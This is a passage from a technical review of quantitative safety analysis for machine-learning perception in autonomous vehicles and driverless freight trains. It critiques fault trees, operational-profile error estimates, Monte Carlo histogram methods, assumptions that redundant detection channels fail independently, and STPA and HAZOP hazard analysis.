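Dai concludes that occlusion and adverse weather are the most significant contributors, but they stand out mostly because their priors are high. The 58.72% for occlusion is the probability that it was present when detection failed, not the share of failures it caused, and occlusion was present almost half the time anyway. The two columns imply that a failure is 1.45 times as likely with occlusion as without it. The same ratio is 1.39 for weather, 1.43 for the fusion limits, 1.42 for a missed object and 1.33 for a non-existent one.

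The priors come from PointPillars results on KITTI, published literature and expert judgement, but Dai does not say which of these sources each prior came from. Dai states in the closing chapter that most of the initial probability tables relied on expert assumptions or hypothetical failure rates because real-world data were not publicly available. The weather prior is especially hard to interpret because Dai defines the detector's operational design domain as daytime and clear weather, where adverse weather should hardly occur.

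The 49.50% prior for occlusion also conflicts with the tree. Occlusion alone is enough to cause a detection failure in the tree, so detection would fail at least 49.50% of the time. The tree needs an event such as "occlusion causes the detector to miss an object", which is much rarer than occlusion, and someone would have to measure how often it happens.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

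*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Yi Dong, Wei Huang and colleagues, offers a way to measure it, at least for classifiers. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, or cells, and calculate

λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier errs on an input from that cell. Together, the Opᵢ make up the operational profile. The night taxi calculation above has the same form, with two cells.

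The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between the closest differently labelled examples in the data sets the size.
2. Estimate the operational profile by smoothing the recorded data into a continuous distribution.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Add up the weighted error rates, along with their uncertainties.

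Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets whose inputs are points in a square. In the main example, with 62,500 cells, a plain average over the cells gave an error rate of 0.30%, and the weighted sum gave 0.49%. The weighted figure is higher because errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where many inputs also fall.

Both figures are well below the 1.80% error rate on ordinary test data. Dong and colleagues see the difference as a sign that the network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But if the test data represent real use, the test error is a direct estimate of λ, so the method may be underestimating it. One possible reason is that the correct labels are unknown in cells that contain no data, so the method uses a majority vote of the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is consistently wrong in such a cell,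 the method treats its answers as correct. The results fit this explanation, since the gap was larger for a dataset with sparse data (8.00% test error, 0.83% estimate) than for one with dense data (0.79% and 0.52%).

Camera images are harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and check only a random sample of cells. They also assume that successive inputs are independent, which is not true of video frames, so λ alone does not determine the probability of a long run of misses.

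### A target for an underwater vehicle

This method uses the fault tree to set the target that the classifier has to meet. Dong and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulation of the underwater vehicle from the first section, which inspects equipment such as pipes. The vehicle's detector, a YOLOv3 network, recognises six kinds of object, including an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. One path in the tree leads from "object misclassified" up to the top event, "loss of safe distance".

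Analysts decide how often they can tolerate the top event, then try different probabilities for the basic events until they find a practical combination that stays within that limit. The probability for "object misclassified" becomes the classifier's target. If the estimated λ is above this target, the developers retrain the network and estimate again. Only errors that matter for safety should count. For example, misclassifying a red traffic light as green is far worse than the reverse.

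The underwater case doesn't complete this loop because Dong and colleagues set no numerical target for the top event. They did estimate λ for two versions of the network, and the estimate was lower after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. On a physical ground robot that reads traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall. An analyst would need to estimate λ again after retraining either network.

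*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) extends a model of fatal accidents from a single operating condition to a set of conditions within the operational design domain. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down an acceptance criterion into numerical requirements for perception, because ISO 21448 gives little quantitative guidance. Werling and colleagues likewise argue that the standard calls for such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it.

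### Histograms instead of single rates

At a conference in November 2024, Noah Carlson of Edge Case Research proposed replacing the single failure probability for each basic event with a histogram. In the slides, *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), Carlson argues that a single probability is fine for hardware but not for software or learned components.

The histograms show the time between violations, where a violation means that a safety measurement crosses its limit. They can distinguish detectors that have the same average rate. For example, two detectors might both average 100 hours between violations, but one has a violation roughly every 100 hours, while the other has ten within a few minutes and then none for 1,000 hours. The second pattern suggests that a particular condition on the road is triggering the errors.

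Carlson then uses Monte Carlo sampling to propagate the histograms up the tree. Each run draws a failure probability for every basic event and combines the values through the gates. A gap of 100 hours between violations, for instance, would correspond to a failure probability of about 1% on a one-hour trip. Many runs produce a histogram for each intermediate event and for the top event. Developers can check the intermediate histograms against road data long before there are enough accidents to check the top event.

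Carlson would judge the top event by its expected value. If the computer draws each input independently and no event appears twice in the tree, that value equals the result of an ordinary calculation with the average probabilities. The histograms then show the spread of possible results but do not change the judgment. They could change it if the draws reflected shared conditions, such as fog that affects two sensors on the same trip.

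Much of the data would have to come from simulation, so Carlson needs a way to check it against the road. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over the bars of the histogram. D is zero if the two histograms are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that on the road 20% of the gaps between violations are short, 30% medium and 50% long, while the simulator gives 10%, 30% and 60%. With the road as P, D is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.5 × ln(5/6), or about 0.047.

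In this example the simulator makes the car look safer than it is. If the road and simulator figures were swapped, the simulator would make the car look less safe than it is, yet D would barely change, at about 0.040. D also becomes infinite if the simulator never produces a kind of gap that occurs on the road, so developers would have to adjust for empty bars. Carlson uses the divergence mainly to decide which differences to investigate first and, after deployment, to compare the conditions the fleet meets with those in the operational design domain.

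Carlson notes that the method depends on the quality of the fault trees, which may omit unknown triggering conditions. Carlson also notes that there is no clear way to decide what divergence is small enough to be safe, and that there may be better histograms than those of time between violations. The slides describe a proposal and contain no measured results.

Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, a conference preview, outlines a related procedure with a clearer stopping rule. The procedure also refines a fault tree with a Bayesian network and runs Monte Carlo simulations on collected data, but it starts from the hypothesis that the automated system is worse than human drivers. If the developers cannot reject that hypothesis based on the results, they have to improve the system.

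Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer (2025), in *The Sotif Meta-Algorithm*, combine quantitative fault trees with statistical hypothesis tests that compare safety metrics between simulation and reality. They updated the approach after applying it in commercial deployments of autonomous vehicles. A hypothesis test takes the amount of data into account, which the divergence alone does not. But with few hours on the road, the test can easily miss a large difference, so passing it is reassuring only if there were enough data to detect one.

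## Independent channels and causes missing from the tree

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the inputs fail independently. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A's failure doesn't make B's failure more likely, P(B given A) is P(B). In the emergency braking example from the first section, the camera and the radar each fail on one trip in 1,000, so the AND gate gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. But if packed snow covers both sensors on one trip in 10,000, both fail at least that often, which is a hundred times the rate the gate gives. The probability of a braking failure then rises from 0.000011 to about 0.00011.

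The snow is a common cause whose branch is missing from the tree. "Snow covers both sensors" should be an input to the OR gate, alongside the AND gate, where it forms a minimal cut set by itself. Anyone who claims that two channels are independent is therefore also claiming that no such branch is missing.

### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) relies heavily on independence. It covers freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The top event is the detection system reporting "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. The paper sets the limit for this event at 10⁻⁷ per hour, partly because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

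Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The module's fault tree has two main routes to the top event. Either the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or both channels fail together, because of their cameras or because both recognition programs miss the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that strict development has removed systematic faults from everything except the recognition, so the result depends almost entirely on how often both programs miss an obstacle.

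The full system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree. The top event therefore requires all six channels to miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of the time and that the system faces two demands every 24 hours, a demand being an obstacle or a spell of degraded images:

One module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 per demand

Three modules: 0.0016³ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

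This is about 300 times better than the limit. (The paper puts a single module at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, while its own inputs give 0.0016 × 2/24, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip does not affect the final figure.)

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses are of obstacles that all six channels miss. These alone contribute

0.04 × 0.01 × 2/24 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The rate is now about 330 times the limit and roughly 100,000 times the paper's figure. To meet the limit, the shared fraction has to stay below about 3 in 100,000. Better channels would not help much, because halving every channel's miss rate divides the paper's result by 64 but only halves the shared part.

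### The case for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the two channels in a module have independent hardware because each has its own cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and the channels do not communicate with each other. They accept that bad weather can affect the cameras in both channels, but expect at least one channel to detect the problem. Dense fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and snow or a sandstorm looks like white noise. The channel then reports a fault and the train stops.

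This argument is convincing for weather that obscures the whole image. But light fog or dusk could hide a distant obstacle while leaving the rest of the image looking normal, and nothing would trigger a fault report from either channel.

They propose two statistical tests for the recognition programs. The first is meant to find kinds of obstacle that a channel cannot detect. A mathematical analysis groups the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes that the network treats alike. For the conventional program, a class consists of the images that take the same path through the code. The tester then draws random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every class has come up at least once.

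How long this takes is the coupon collector's problem, named after the collector who keeps buying packets until the set is complete. If class i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₗx))] dx

Seeing all of ten equally likely classes takes about 29 draws on average. The tester then adds a hypothetical class of undetected obstacles with probability pᵤ, calculates how many draws would very probably reveal it, and keeps drawing until reaching that number. If no undetected obstacle turns up, the tester concludes with the chosen confidence that the list of classes is complete.

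Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this test to counting misses, which they say takes too many images when misses are rare. It is doubtful that the test needs fewer. To have a 95% chance of drawing a class with probability pᵤ at least once, the tester needs about 3/pᵤ images, or 30,000 for a class that makes up one obstacle in 10,000. The same 30,000 images without a miss would support a direct claim that the miss rate is below one in 10,000. The test also can't reveal a kind of obstacle that the database does not contain.

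The second test compares the two channels. For every image, an algorithm picks out the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for association between two variables, shows whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain or restructure the network. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are also independent, and they multiply their probabilities.

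That conclusion would follow if misses depended only on where the pixels are, but they also depend on what the pixels contain. One channel might recognise a fallen tree by its outline and the other by its bark, and a layer of snow would hide both. The test could also reject a good pair of channels, since two competent detectors should both use the pixels that show the tree.

Counting joint misses would be a more direct way to detect dependence. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, both should miss the same obstacle in about 16 of 10,000 cases, and a much higher count would show that the channels are dependent. However, the limit for the whole system is one joint miss in about 830,000 demands. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit would take about 2.5 million demands without a joint miss.

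### What the standards allow

Gleirscher and colleagues note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a route to fail-safe design only for random hardware faults. The standard does not account for errors from imperfect training, so they would certify the detection system under UL 4600 instead.

ISO 26262 lets car makers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues conclude that perception channels cannot meet it alone because of their remaining uncertainty, so each channel in their design keeps its original level, ASIL B.

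The two designs also use different voting rules. The train brakes as soon as one module disagrees, which is relatively safe because signalling keeps other trains away. A car that braked hard whenever one sensor reported something could be hit from behind. Werling and colleagues therefore have the car switch to a fallback trajectory only when two of three channels report a problem. This reduces false alarms, but the car won't switch if two channels miss the same pedestrian. The train calculation covers only demands with an obstacle or degraded images, so it doesn't show how often the train would stop on a clear track.

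### How often detectors fail together

Software engineers encountered this problem long before neural networks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and most of these shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake.

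Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, provide recent measurements for neural networks. They ran seven object detectors on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA and recorded, for each pair, the share of objects that both got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. Errors include false detections as well as misses. The two shares add up to the sum of the detectors' individual error rates, which makes it possible to calculate the largest overlap that independence would allow:

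| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Maximum if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (similar designs) | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD (smallest overlap of all pairs) | 7.1% | 3.9% |

With overlap of this size within each module, the train would still meet its limit, provided that the three modules remained independent of one another. If both channels of each module missed together four times as often as assumed, the final rate would rise 64-fold to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

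More worryingly, five different networks all made an error on the same 4.4% of objects. The pairwise figures imply individual error rates of roughly 14% to 23%, so if the errors were independent, all five networks would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. Using separate cameras did not solve the problem either. One network was wrong on 19.4% of objects with a single camera, and when a second camera was added 30 cm to the side, it was still wrong on 15.5% in both views.

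These were general-purpose detectors in a simulator, and part of the overlap may come from distant or hidden objects that no detector could find. The percentages do not carry over to a railway, but they suggest that a shared fraction of 3 in 100,000 would be very hard to reach with cameras alone.

Different kinds of sensor should have fewer failures in common. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera and lidar detection on 187,544 objects from the nuScenes driving dataset. The lidar missed but the camera found 13.7% of the pedestrians and 5.3% of the cars, so the camera makes up for some of the lidar's misses. However, both sensors get worse with distance, which is a common cause present on every trip. Their joint coverage fell from about 0.95 within 10 metres to about 0.42 beyond 50 metres.

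In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) add that software, calibration and combined faults can violate the common assumption that sensors degrade independently. They released 94 routines that simulate faults in recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Developers could use these routines to check how their own channels fail together.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) finds that redundancy can shorten testing only if the correlation between the channels' errors is extremely low. Engineers could then test each channel separately, over far fewer kilometres than the whole system would need, and multiply the failure probabilities. The paper presents evidence that networks using the same sensor's data generally do not meet this condition. One remedy it suggests is to train networks specifically to make different errors.

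### Drawing the shared causes

Once analysts know about a shared cause, they can model it with a Bayesian network. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares such a network with a fault tree for a two-sensor perception system, using invented but plausible data. In the tree, small objects and occlusion impair sensor 1, dense traffic and distance impair sensor 2, and an AND gate joins the sensors. The Bayesian network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, since vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. Dense traffic can then impair sensor 1 through occlusion, as well as sensor 2.

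The arrows in a causal Bayesian network run from cause to effect, so analysts can use it to estimate the effect of a change as well as to see what tends to occur together. In an example from Gansch and colleagues, bright scenes have fewer misses, but only because they are usually sunny. Brightening every image would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

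In the two-sensor example, the analysts can also break down the effect of dense traffic on missed objects. About 82% of the effect comes through sensor 2 alone and 2% through occlusion and sensor 1 alone. The remaining 16% or so arises because dense traffic weakens both sensors at once, which the tree leaves out. With real data, this share could be much larger or smaller, and Gansch and colleagues say that their approach still needs validation on a real system.

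### Searching for unlisted causes

A Bayesian network, like a fault tree, contains only the causes its builders thought of. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) used a Bayesian network's poor predictions to look for missing causes. They recorded lidar data, mostly on European motorways, and ran a neural detector on the recordings. Experts drew a network in which occlusion, reflections and truncation (an object only partly in view) lead to missed objects. Adee and colleagues then estimated the network's probabilities from 80% of the data.

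They then checked the other 20% for surprises. For each object, they took the probability the network had assigned to the actual outcome and calculated what share of the training data had a probability at least as low. If this share was below 5%, they counted the object as surprising. They sent a scene to the experts if more than 5% of its objects were surprising. On average, the experts had to look at only 3.68% of the test scenes.

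Of 62 scenes flagged for missed objects, the experts saw a possible new triggering condition in 33. They most often named traffic density and vehicle dimensions, and in five scenes cars loaded on a trailer. Some suggestions, such as errors in the data labels, were not triggering conditions at all. Adee and colleagues added three of the candidates to the network in turn and counted the flagged scenes again:

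| Added cause of missed objects | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | accepted |
| Motorway or urban road | −4.2% | inconclusive, too little urban data |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) | +29.0% | rejected |

Traffic density also explained occlusion, where it halved the number of flagged scenes. So the search had found a cause that acts along two paths, and an AND gate can hide such a cause.

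The method addresses Carlson's worry about unknown triggering conditions, but only for conditions that occur in the recordings and that an expert can recognise. The trailer idea was not tested because the data had no labels for it. Adee and colleagues also concede that the network may be incomplete even after many rounds, and that traffic density might only be a proxy for a third factor.

### Starting from control actions

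System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) needs no recordings, so developers can use it before they have built a vehicle. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied it to an autonomous vehicle in five steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. They chose a single hazard, getting too close to a pedestrian.
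2. Draw the control structure, meaning the controllers, actuators and sensors and the signals between them.
3. Find unsafe control actions by asking of each command what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short. One result was "the motion controller gives no braking command".
4. Describe loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, such as a poor estimate of the car's own motion.
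5. Look for triggering conditions in the surroundings that could set off each scenario. Graubohm and colleagues added this step to the usual method.

The analysis covered two hazardous behaviours, failing to stop and leaving the lane towards a pedestrian. These yielded 12 unsafe control actions, not counting two by a remote human operator, and 103 loss scenarios. Of the scenarios, 55 could involve a functional insufficiency, while the rest were mainly hardware and communication failures. The analysis linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, including a low sun that dazzles the sensors. These conditions are deliberately broad categories, so their number is a poor guide to how many a full analysis would find.

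Some of the conditions were each linked to more than 40 scenarios. An analyst could use such a list to look for common causes in a fault tree by checking whether a condition appears under both inputs of an AND gate.

STPA does not solve the completeness problem, though. Graubohm and colleagues stress that it looks for the causes of hazards already identified, an aim they compare to that of fault tree analysis. If the analysts miss a hazardous behaviour in the early steps, all of its unsafe actions, scenarios and triggers will be missing too. Graubohm and colleagues also leave open how to check that an analysis was thorough enough.

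Molloy and McDermid consider STPA useful for whole vehicles but prefer a HAZOP for perception, which processes information rather than controlling anything (*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, 2022). They adapted the usual guide words and added "intermittent", for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again or keeps reclassifying. Their example is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Each time, it discarded her previous path, so it mispredicted where she was going. An analyst whose fault tree contained only "pedestrian missed" would have overlooked this repeated reclassification.

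### Why keep the tree

Recent research on ISO 21448 makes little use of fault trees. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) compares the methods in 51 papers. The comparison includes STPA, Bayesian networks, causal models and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but not fault trees. This is only weak evidence that engineers have abandoned them, since the review covers a small sample of research papers rather than industrial practice, and the standard recommends cause trees. Patel and colleagues also find drawbacks in the alternatives. Bayesian networks need extensive data, and STPA requires expertise in modelling control structures.

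Gansch and colleagues argue for replacing fault trees in complex systems, but they accept that a tree structure is usually adequate for a well-defined system architecture. They see the difficulty as coming from the environment, where weather, traffic and visibility influence one another. An analyst could therefore keep the tree for the sensors, voters and brakes, and use a Bayesian network to estimate how often road conditions make several channels fail at once.

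The explicit gate in the train study is useful because it shows that the calculation multiplies six miss rates. A critic can therefore add a fraction of misses shared by all six channels and see within a few lines that the result depends on it. To include these shared misses, the tree needs only one more basic event, "all six channels miss the obstacle for the same reason", but estimating its probability would require testing the channels together on the same obstacles.
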